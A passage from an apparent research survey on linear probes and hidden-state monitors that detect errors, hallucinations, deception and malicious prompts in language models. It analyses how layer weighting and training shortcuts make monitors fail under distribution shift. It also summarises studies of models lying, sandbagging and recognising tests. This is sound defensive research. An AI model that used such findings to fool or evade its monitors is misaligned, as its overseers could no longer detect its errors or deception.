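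Wording therefore still affects the middle layers, where many truth probes peak. Rizwan and colleagues found that general text classification got worse at around 40% to 60% of depth, which is hard to reconcile with the truth probes for Llama models that peaked at 39% to 56%. But the tasks differ, and a trained probe can pick out one useful direction in a state that is otherwise poorly organized. Rizwan and colleagues did not test error monitors, so their results show which cues are available at each depth but not which ones a monitor would use.

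### A constructed example with a shortcut in eight layers

This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. A monitor reads one score from each of 32 layers. Every score has a variance of 1 within each class, and the scores from any two layers have a correlation of 0.5. The true gap between errors and non-errors is 1.0 in every layer. In the training data, a shortcut adds 0.8 to the gap in eight layers, raising it to 1.8. In later use, the shortcut may vanish (a gap of 1.0 in those layers) or reverse (a gap of 0.2).

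The plain average has a gap in training of (8 × 1.8 + 24 × 1.0)/32 = 1.2. By the averaging formula, its variance is 0.5 + 0.5/32 = 0.516, which gives a spread of 0.718. The SNR is therefore 1.2/0.718 = 1.67, and the AUROC is Φ(1.67/√2) = 0.881. If the shortcut vanishes, the gap falls to 1.0 and the AUROC to 0.838. If the shortcut reverses, the gap falls to 0.8 and the AUROC to 0.785.

The weights with the highest SNR in training are Fisher's, Σ⁻¹d. Here the weight on layer i works out as

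w(i) = 2 · (d(i) − 38.4/33),

where d(i) is the layer's gap and 38.4 is the sum of all the gaps. Each shortcut layer gets a weight of 1.273 and each clean layer gets −0.327. The weighted gap in training is

8 × 1.273 × 1.8 − 24 × 0.327 × 1.0 = 10.47.

With these weights, the variance of the combined score is also 10.47, so its standard deviation is 3.24 and the SNR is 10.47/3.24 = 3.24, which gives an AUROC of 0.989. If the shortcut vanishes, the gap drops to 2.33 and the AUROC to 0.694. If it reverses, the gap is −5.82 and the AUROC is 0.102, so the monitor ranks most errors below most non-errors.

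The negative weights arise because subtracting the clean layers isolates the shortcut. Subtracting the mean of the 24 clean layers from the mean of the eight shortcut layers cancels the true gap, which is the same in both groups, and the noise that all layers share. This leaves the shortcut's 0.8, with a spread of √(0.5/8 + 0.5/24) = 0.289, for an SNR of 2.77. The difference contains no information about errors, yet in training it separates the classes better than the average does. The squared SNRs of the average and the difference add up to that of the best weights, 2.79 + 7.68 = 10.47, so nearly three quarters of the total comes from the shortcut alone.

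| Monitor | AUROC in training | Shortcut vanishes | Shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean layer | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| One shortcut layer | 0.898 | 0.760 | 0.556 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.785 |
| Weights in proportion to each layer's gap | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.754 |
| Best weights, none negative | 0.955 | 0.827 | 0.575 |
| Best weights | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.102 |

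A designer who picked the single layer with the best training score would choose a shortcut layer, and the monitor would score 0.556 after a reversal. The plain average does much better, so reading more layers can make a monitor more robust if it weights them equally. Weighting the layers in proportion to their gaps, as full shrinkage of the covariances would do here, is almost as safe. Forbidding negative weights prevents the collapse to 0.102, but the best remaining weights ignore the clean layers, which leaves little protection against a reversal.

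Some real monitors learn such weights. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes one that trains a probe on each layer and then fits a weight for each probe's score, so training also determines which layers count most. This procedure does not distinguish a layer with a better error signal from one with a stronger shortcut.

Learned weights gain 10.8 points of AUROC over the plain average on familiar data in the example, but the two never differed by more than 0.72 points in Guo and colleagues' 18 conditions. Guo and colleagues' data therefore probably contained no strong shortcut confined to a few layers. A large advantage for learned weights on familiar data may come from a real signal in particular layers, but it is a good reason to look for a shortcut before using the monitor.

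### The same shortcut in every layer

Now suppose the shortcut adds 0.8 in all 32 layers, with everything else unchanged. The gap in training is then 1.8 in every layer and in the average, while averaging still reduces the spread to 0.718.

| Monitor | AUROC in training | Shortcut vanishes | Shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.898 | 0.760 | 0.556 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.962 | 0.838 | 0.578 |

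Averaging across layers gives a training score 0.064 higher than a single layer does, but after a reversal it adds only 0.022 to a score that is already close to chance. Averaging reduces the noise that differs between layers but does not reduce a bias they share. The higher training score could easily mislead a designer, because the averaged monitor's score falls by 0.384 from training to reversal, compared with 0.342 for the single layer.

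Comparing the average with learned weights doesn't reveal the shortcut in this case. When all the gaps are equal, Σ⁻¹d gives every layer the same weight, so the two monitors are identical. Guo and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a shortcut spread over all layers. Such shortcuts are plausible because the residual stream carries a cue such as topic forward from the layer that first writes it.

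### How much probes depend on spelling, prompts and datasets

Experiments have measured several ways that real probes depend on superficial features, but few varied the layer the probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied typing mistakes. They trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. The probe read the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, such as hitting a neighboring key or replacing a question mark with a period.

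At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and resetting the threshold could not recover the loss. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden the problem. According to a judge model, the three models tested still understood the same intent in 94.6% of altered prompts, including some with a typo in every second word.

A probe that misses a malicious prompt when only its spelling changes is relying on more than the user's intent. Typos are not strictly a shortcut, though, because they did not predict the label in training.

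David and colleagues measured how typos changed hidden states at four depths in each model. A typo rotated the state at its own token by an average of 43° to 56°, with no consistent trend across depth, and the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Since all the measured depths shifted by similar amounts, reading more layers at the same token may not help much, but they tested the probes only at layer 31, so this remains untested.

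Probes that covered the whole message lost at most 0.5 points of detection, while the single-token probe lost 12.0. When the typos were in every second word, however, a neural-network probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, more than the single-token probe's 6.9. Probes that could favor some tokens over others lost about 4 points. In the two constructed examples, averaging similarly helps when a disturbance affects a few readings and fails when it affects most of them.

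The study of instruction pairs did compare layers, though only three. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been given an honest or a deceptive instruction while it processed the same factual statement. Across the probes they varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer (20, 25 or 31 of 42). They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC on three other deception datasets each choice explained:

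| Choice | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The layer's small share fits the plateaus in the layer sweeps, since all three layers lie between about half and three quarters of the way through the network. This result does not show that early layers would work as well, and the experiment did not combine layers.

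Natarajan and colleagues cite the large share for the instructions and the small share for the facts as evidence that such probes detect intent. But the numbers would be the same if each probe had learned features of its own instruction's wording, which attention carries into the response. Some probes did transfer very well to deception that involved none of the training prompts. The standard pair scored 0.984 on one dataset where the model tries to convince a user of something. But the same pair scored 0.374, below chance, on another dataset, where the model faces pressure to lie about facts it knows. It also tended to flag harmless fiction.

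A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. Choosing pairs this way raised scores by an average of 0.108 across ten datasets. The later version of the study, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reports a gain of only 0.032 from using a single probe for all datasets.

The dataset a prompt comes from can be a shortcut too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was enough to label those prompts correctly. A linear classifier identified the dataset correctly 86.4% of the time from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and 89.1% from layer 31.

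To count shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. He trained a probe on these features, then retrained it without each dataset in turn. If w(j) is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w(j, −i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r(j) = min over i of w(j, −i)/w(j).

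A retention near 1 means that the feature's weight does not depend on any one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 in Llama and 44% did in Gemma-3-27B. Moving the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%, so the exact count means little. Removing all 14 Llama shortcuts changed the AUROC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features taking over their role, and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the probe's failures. Deleting a short list of bad features is thus unlikely to fix a monitor.

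### What each check rules out

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels or a control task | The probe succeeds by memorizing | Any cue that goes with the real labels |
| Length-only or text-only baseline | Length or simple word patterns explain the whole score | Cues too complex for the baseline |
| Matched pairs | The probe uses a cue that is equal within each pair | Cues that still differ within pairs |
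| Held-out error types | The probe knows only the marks of particular types | Cues common to all types, such as a template |
| Held-out datasets | The probe knows only the habits of particular datasets | Cues common to all the datasets |

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for grammar probes. In the part-of-speech control, each word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but the second layer's probes were much more selective. Which layer was better therefore depended on whether the comparison accounted for memorization. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes were more selective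 than neural-network probes of similar accuracy on the part-of-speech task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is hardly a language task, since the best solution is to memorize the tags and guess the most frequent one for unknown words. A bigger problem for monitors is that a probe can be highly selective without reading the intended property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* says high selectivity indicates that the state genuinely encodes it. A probe that measures answer length, for example, would be highly selective because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. In the eight-layer example, the best weights score 0.989 on the real labels and would score about 0.5 on new examples with random ones. That is a high selectivity of about 0.49, yet the same monitor scores 0.102 after a reversal.

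A control can also target one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might predict success from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position cannot explain their whole score.

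Length should have its own baseline because it can be a strong predictor. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and the type of question and case raised this only to 0.858. But the relation depends on the task. For short, targeted questions in the same study, the AUROC for length was 0.449.

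A stricter test compares errors and non-errors of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four groups by length, and its hidden-state detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 within each group. Length differences between the groups cannot explain those scores. The detector scored 0.865 on the longest tenth of outputs, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 examples.

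Text-only baselines help test whether a probe relies on wording. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 94.0% accurate and the best text-only classifier was 86.0% accurate. On queries with misleading wording, accuracy was 60.5% for the probe and 38.6% for the text-only classifier. The probe clearly used information that the baselines missed, but it still depended partly on wording, since it lost about a third of its accuracy.

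Detectors can perform much worse when researchers remove the words that reveal the label. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that AUROC dropped by 8 to 38 points for detectors of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In *The Illusion of Intent*, scores for detectors of malicious prompts fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Scores this far below chance mean that the remaining cues pointed the wrong way, as they do for the best weights after a reversal.

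Matched pairs avoid the need to delete anything. If both members of a pair have the same topic, length and format, a monitor can't use those cues to rank one above the other. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* applied a related design to probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognizes a test. Once the data partly separated being a test from looking like a benchmark, the probes mostly followed the benchmark format. But pairs control only for the features their designer thought to match. Natarajan and colleagues' pairs, for example, had identical responses but different instructions.

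Holding out error types from training tests whether a probe has learned more than the features specific to each type. Goel and colleagues' probe detected a fifth type of arithmetic error after training on four, but all five types came from the same 12 templates.

Holding out whole datasets is a stricter test, and it lowered the AUROC of Fomin's Llama probe from 0.996 to 0.912. The training data may still include a dataset similar to the one held out. When Fomin held out both datasets of directly harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

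This check can also change which layer looks best. On held-out prompts with instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, Fomin's probe was 7.4% accurate at layer 19 and 63.1% at layer 31. On several other datasets, the layer hardly mattered. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested every fifth layer for signs of a writer's language proficiency. Probes on the middle layers of the larger models did best on familiar data but unexpectedly lost accuracy on other collections of texts.

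A designer should run these checks on the finished monitor as well as on each layer's probe. In the eight-layer example, each layer on its own stays above chance after the shortcut reverses, with an AUROC of 0.556 or 0.760, but the best-weighted combination of their scores falls to 0.102. Testing the 32 probes separately would reveal some weak layers but not the combined monitor's reversed ranking.

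## Combining layers, tested on unfamiliar data

Judging by the constructed examples, an equal average of layers should work fairly well on new data if a shortcut sits in a few layers, and badly if it runs through all of them. Published tests on real models give less clear evidence, because most compare single layers, and those that include a monitor reading every layer usually change something else too. They do show which depths transfer best, which gives some idea of whether adding layers would help.

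### Truth and output as rival labels

If a model answers truthfully, a probe trained on its states can learn to detect either whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to call it true. Both fit the training labels equally well, and they give different results only when the model answers incorrectly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve datasets of two-choice questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a Bob prompt makes the model accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

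Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer on Alice prompts and applied them to Bob prompts. They scored the probes only on questions where the two names call for different answers, so an AUROC near 1 means a probe follows the truth and an AUROC near 0 means it follows the model's output. Probes in the early layers gave little signal. Those in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, and results in the later layers were less predictable.

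The later layers still encoded the truth. When the researchers trained a probe on final-layer states from Bob prompts, using the correct labels, it scored about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice prompts. But in these layers, a probe trained on one kind of prompt was less likely to find a direction that also worked on the other. The model's upcoming output acts like the reversing shortcut in the eight-layer example. It predicts the label in training, points to the wrong label afterwards, and is easiest to detect late in the network.

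Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest informative layer, the first one that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (best AUROC − 0.5),

where both scores come from held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer scores 0.95, the rule takes the first layer that reaches 0.93. It gives up a little accuracy on familiar data to read the state before the output has taken over.

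The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. The best method compared the states after a "true" and a "false" completion, and recovered 75% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. Those two probes had average AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap gives an AUROC of about 0.79. An ordinary logistic probe on the last prompt token recovered 68% of the gap.

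It is unclear how far this carries over to natural mistakes. Fine-tuning a model to change its answer whenever it sees a certain name may mostly add a switch near the output and leave the middle layers alone, which would make them look unusually trustworthy.

### Five distances from the training data

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied models' own, natural errors over a wider range of shifts. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test data fixed and moves the training data away in steps, always with 1,800 training examples. They trained more than 2,000 probes with it. For a monitor tested on SciQ, a set of science questions, the steps are as follows:

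| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1,800 SciQ answers |
| Leave-one-out | 200 answers from each of nine other datasets, some with questions and some with summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 answers to medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 summaries from each of three datasets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 summaries of chat dialogues |

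The monitors predict AlignScore, a number that a smaller language model assigns to an answer according to how well it agrees with a reference answer. Because this is a sliding scale with no fixed line between errors and non-errors, Stacey and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) in place of AUROC. They discard answers one at a time, starting with the one the monitor rates most uncertain, and record the average quality of the answers that remain. The area under the resulting curve is then placed on a scale between random and perfect discarding:

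PRR = (area for the monitor − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order).

If three of four answers are right, a perfect monitor discards the wrong one first, and the average quality of the remaining answers runs 0.75, 1, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.94. A monitor that discards the wrong answer second gets 0.75, 0.67, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.85. Random discarding averages 0.75, so the second monitor gains 0.10 over random and the perfect monitor gains 0.19. The second monitor's PRR is the ratio of those gains, which is 0.56 when calculated from unrounded values. If it discarded the wrong answer last, its PRR would be −1.44. Random discarding scores 0 on PRR but 0.5 on AUROC, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

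The next table gives the PRR for three datasets with answers of about two words. The first number in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second is for Gemma-2-9B.

| Monitor | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, middle layer | 0.63, 0.58 | 0.46, 0.35 | 0.26, 0.11 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.21 |
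| Neural network, final layer | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.26, 0.34 | −0.12, −0.03 | −0.14, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.08 |
| SATMD, all layers | 0.30, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.27 | −0.15, −0.06 | 0.21, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.22 |
| SATRMD, all layers | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.17, 0.33 | −0.11, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.34 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.64 |

The last row is the probability the model gave its own answer. It needs no training, so a change of training data cannot affect it. Under every shift, it beat all four trained monitors in the table. Of the existing methods tested, only one hybrid that already includes this probability did better in a shifted setting, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 for Llama in the leave-one-out test.

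The settings do not form a strict order of difficulty. The middle-layer monitor did worse after training on one question dataset than after training on three sets of summaries, although summaries are a different task. The variety of the training data seems to matter, as well as its similarity to the test data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix several such factors.

On long answers, which average about 38 words, every method failed. The middle-layer monitor for Llama fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the answer's own probability was useless from the start, at −0.01. The quality score is part of the problem. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, a bare "yes" or "no" scores low on AlignScore, so a probe can gain by detecting whether the model elaborated. When GPT-5 judged the answers in both training and testing, the middle-layer monitor's PRR on this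 dataset was 0.69 in-distribution, 0.31 in the leave-one-out test and 0.46 after training on summaries. When AlignScore was used for both, the figures were 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19.

### Which depths transfer

In a smaller comparison, Stacey and colleagues averaged results for Llama and Gemma over two short-answer datasets and PubMedQA. The middle and final layers scored similarly in-distribution, with PRRs of 0.58 and 0.52 respectively. Averaged over the leave-one-out and different-task settings, the middle layer scored 0.27 and the final layer 0.06. In-distribution scores alone might therefore have given a designer little reason to prefer the middle layer.

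They repeated the sweep on six models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Falcon and Qwen families. These are the averages:

| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
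| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Final | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The first column shows the same long plateau as the layer sweeps, but the plateau shrinks as the data becomes less familiar. The final layer's score is 93% of the middle layer's on familiar data, 78% in the leave-one-out test and 25% on a different task. The earliest layer in the table is already weaker on familiar data, and it scores less than half as high as the middle layer in both other tests.

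This matters for averaging, although Stacey and colleagues did not average scores over layers or test any other monitor that reads the full hidden states of all layers together. The earlier two-layer calculation showed that averaging in a weaker layer hurts performance unless that layer is nearly as good as the stronger one. On familiar data most layers come close to meeting that condition, but under a large shift only those around the middle do. An average over a band of middle layers should therefore transfer better than an average over the whole network, though none of these studies compared the two.

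The best place for the band is not always the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the best layer was eight layers past the middle, at a depth fraction of 0.72. It scored 0.34 in the leave-one-out test, compared with 0.09 for the middle layer. Qwen's probes also peaked deeper than Llama's in the layer sweeps described earlier. The in-distribution score peaked at the same layer, so a designer could have used it to choose the right one. Across all six models, the layer with the highest in-distribution score would have had a PRR at most 0.09 below that of the best layer under each shift. In-distribution scores are therefore fairly reliable for choosing a layer, although they are poor at predicting how much worse the other layers will do under shift.

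Most of these numbers come from a single training run, and results vary between runs. Stacey and colleagues trained five probes on each of two Llama layers and tested them on SciQ. The middle layer averaged 0.51 in the leave-one-out test and 0.29 on a different task, while the final layer averaged 0.08 and −0.02. The standard deviation between runs reached 0.10 for the middle layer and 0.18 for the final one. That variation is too small to explain the gap between the layers, but it could explain gaps of a few hundredths in the table.

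The choice of tokens made a similar difference. Averaging the middle layer's states over the whole response gave 0.59 in-distribution, and reading only the last token gave 0.57. Training on a different task lowered the scores to 0.20 and 0.08, respectively.

### Monitors that already read every layer

SATMD and SATRMD, the all-layer monitors in the first PRR table, come from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language* *Models*. They measure how unusual a state is. For each layer, the researchers collect the states of tokens from good answers and compute their mean μ and their table of variances and covariances Σ. A new token's state h then gets the score

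(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where good answers vary little. Averaging over the tokens leaves one number per layer. The monitor condenses these numbers into ten combinations that capture most of their variation, and a linear regression learns how much weight each combination gets. SATRMD also subtracts the distance from ordinary background text.

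Vazhentsev and colleagues ran their own leave-one-out test on Llama-3.1-8B. Their best monitor, which combined SATRMD with the answer's probability, beat the probability alone on four of seven measures. It raised PRR from 0.405 to 0.770 on MMLU, but only from 0.582 to 0.644 on SciQ. A neural network that read the middle layer scored −0.097 and 0.091 on the same two datasets, so on these figures reading every layer looks far safer than reading one.

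The comparison is not very reliable. Stacey and colleagues tested the same kind of middle-layer monitor on the same model and dataset, also in a leave-one-out setting, and it scored 0.57 on SciQ. Training details evidently changed the single-layer baseline's score by almost half the distance between chance and a perfect score, which is more than the all-layer method's claimed advantage. In the second study, SATMD and SATRMD did worse than the middle layer under every shift for Llama, but SATRMD did better in two of the four shifted settings for Gemma.

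Neither result isolates the effect of depth, because these monitors take distances as input while the neural network takes the states themselves. The way the monitors fit their weights may also hurt their performance. Stacey and colleagues trained several linear regressions on the same middle-layer states and tested them on a task not used in training. One that learned its weights in small steps reached a PRR of 0.26. An exact least-squares fit reached 0.05, or 0.16 when it used condensed features, as SATMD does.

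The same study also tested one-layer and two-layer versions of Uhead, a monitor built from a small transformer. These layers are inside the monitor, and both versions read the language model's attention patterns and token probabilities. Both scored 0.63 on Llama's short answers in-distribution, but after training on a different task, the one-layer version scored 0.16 and the two-layer version scored −0.27. This suggests that a more complex monitor may do worse on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show how many of the language model's layers a monitor should read.

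Mallen and colleagues also used all the layers to build an alarm for unusual questions. They ran the probe at each layer, joined the scores into one list per question, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the lists from easy Alice questions. The alarm measured how far a new question's list was from that distribution. It distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was fitted without any Bob prompts or hard questions. Averaging picks out what the scores have in common across layers, while this alarm can respond when the scores don't match in their usual way, such as when the probe rates a statement true at a middle layer but false at a late one.

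This use of depth is promising for models that represent the right answer internally but give a wrong one. However, the 0.95 result calls for the same caution as the prompt-injection detectors of Belrose and colleagues. Every question that should trigger the alarm contained the name Bob, and none of the others did, so the detector may have responded to the effects of the name rather than to the wrong answer.

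The transfer results of Suresh and colleagues, described earlier, are the closest thing to a clean test of how the number of layers affects performance. For one model, their attention-based monitor did 1.6% worse than the best training layer, yet it always beat a majority vote of all layers by at least 1.3%. The vote must have done about 3% worse than the single layer for that model. Because a vote ignores how confident each probe is, this is stronger evidence against voting than against averaging, but it does show that including every layer doesn't guarantee better transfer.

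### When layers point in opposite directions

Probes do worse on deception than on factual error, often scoring well below chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The training data combined labeled examples made with an existing benchmark's method and 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The four test sets came from Liars' Bench, in which models lie for several reasons. In Convincing Game, the model tries to persuade a user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In Gender Secret, it denies knowing the user's gender. In Harm-Pressure Choice, it picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question, and in Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

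The second and third columns below give the AUROC of logistic probes. The last column gives the calculated AUROC for an average of the two layers' scores, using the earlier formula for two layers with Gaussian scores, equal spread and an assumed correlation of 0.5.

| Test set | 20% depth | 66% depth | Calculated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
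| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Moving the probe deeper improved results on the first two sets but ruined them on the third. No single depth suits all four sets, and averaging the two layers doesn't solve this. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the calculated average avoids the worse layer's result but performs only at about chance. On the last set, both layers rank most lies below most honest answers, and averaging makes this reversed ranking more consistent. The mean over the four sets is 0.49 for the early layer, 0.46 for the deeper one and 0.47 for the average.

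At the usual threshold of 0.5, the logistic probes caught at most 1% of the lies in the last set. Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer and note that the original benchmark reported similarly low scores. Reversing the probe's sign would work on this set but spoil the result on Convincing Game, and a designer would need labeled examples to know which sign to use.

The states do contain a usable signal. After each response, the researchers asked the model whether it had just been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained new probes at that point on half of each test set. On the other half, the probes scored 1.00 for both self-description sets at both depths. For Harm-Pressure Choice, they scored 0.75 at the early layer and 0.82 at the deeper one, whereas probes trained on other lies transferred better to the early layer. The comparison is loose because the new probes read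 a different token.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the early layer does better on harm-pressure questions because it still holds surface cues about harmful content. They tested only two depths and ran no significance tests, so this explanation is a guess. They propose a set of specialist probes with a gate that picks one for each input. The gate would have to identify the kind of lie before picking a probe, and it could fail on a new kind just as a probe does.

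### A different layer or a different direction

A probe can fail on new data because the signal has moved to another layer. If fabrications are readable at layer 12 and omissions at layer 24, for example, a monitor that reads both layers would solve the problem. But the signal may instead be readable at the same layer along a different direction, in which case each added layer adds another probe that points in the wrong direction.

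*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and attributes failed transfer between domains to changed directions in activation space, not to mismatched layers. Its probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. A single direction was not enough to detect deception (AUROC 0.61 to 0.80), but probes that used five or more directions recovered the signal.

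The cost of a changed direction is easy to estimate. If the noise is equally large in all directions, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps only a share cos θ of its signal-to-noise ratio:

new SNR = old SNR · cos θ.

Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.12 between the directions for different hallucination datasets. At that cosine, a probe with an SNR of 3 (an AUROC of 0.98) on one dataset would drop to an SNR of 0.36 (an AUROC of 0.60) on another. Averaging 32 such probes, one per layer, would raise the AUROC only to 0.64 if each were misaligned by the same angle and their scores had a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

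Results from Stacey and colleagues also favor the explanation that the directions changed. They compressed the states at layer 16 of Llama into the two dimensions most useful for predicting answer quality in the training data. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between predicted and true quality was 0.54 after in-distribution training and about 0.27 after training on summaries. On PubMedQA, the same change in training data lowered it from 0.35 to −0.09. New linear probes trained on each dataset worked, so the layer still contained the information and only its relation to the old probe had changed.

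*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* proposes a remedy that uses only a single state. It projects the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onto a few of the directions along which the training data vary most. On three held-out deception datasets, this brought transfer close to the level of probes trained on the test data. The directions are hard to choose without labels from the new dataset, so the paper uses a language model to examine the examples that score highest and lowest on each direction and rate whether that direction is likely to transfer.

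Changing the training data can also help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, adding examples in varied styles restored mean AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Moustafa and colleagues varied the kind of lie instead, training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. This mixture was not the best training set for any of the four test sets, and at the early layer it was the worst on average. Rewriting the same lies in new styles teaches a probe to ignore style, but adding other kinds of lie may not prepare it for a model that denies dangerous knowledge if none of them resembles that denial.

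Access to the whole network does not prevent weaker performance on unfamiliar data either. Anthropic elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to report whether they had lied. Fine-tuning can change the processing in many layers, so this detector was not limited to reading one layer. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it had trained on, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

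### Shifts that a single layer survives

Some studies report much better transfer. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers as detectors that read one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and predict whether the model's answer is correct. They trained each detector on one of four question datasets and tested it on the other three. They fixed the layer at 19 of 28 to avoid tuning it on the test data. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. In-distribution scores, using the best layer for each dataset, were 0.82 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 0.94, respectively.

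This is a mild shift by the standards of ProbeDrift. Three of the four datasets contain short factual questions with open answers, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, is multiple-choice. The detectors also had far more data, with over 31,000 labeled answers for TriviaQA alone. The mildness of the shift probably matters more than the extra data, since quadrupling the training set for Stacey and colleagues' middle-layer probe raised its PRR only from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out test and from 0.30 to 0.32 on a different task.

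Bhatnagar and colleagues also report strong results for a detector trained on all four datasets at once. Its training data included each test dataset, so those results show that one detector can handle several datasets, but not whether it works on unfamiliar ones. Intermediate layers beat the final one, with performance peaking at about layer 20 for Qwen, but the layers were compared only on familiar data. The experiment shows that one well-chosen layer can be enough for similar datasets, but leaves open whether several would do better.

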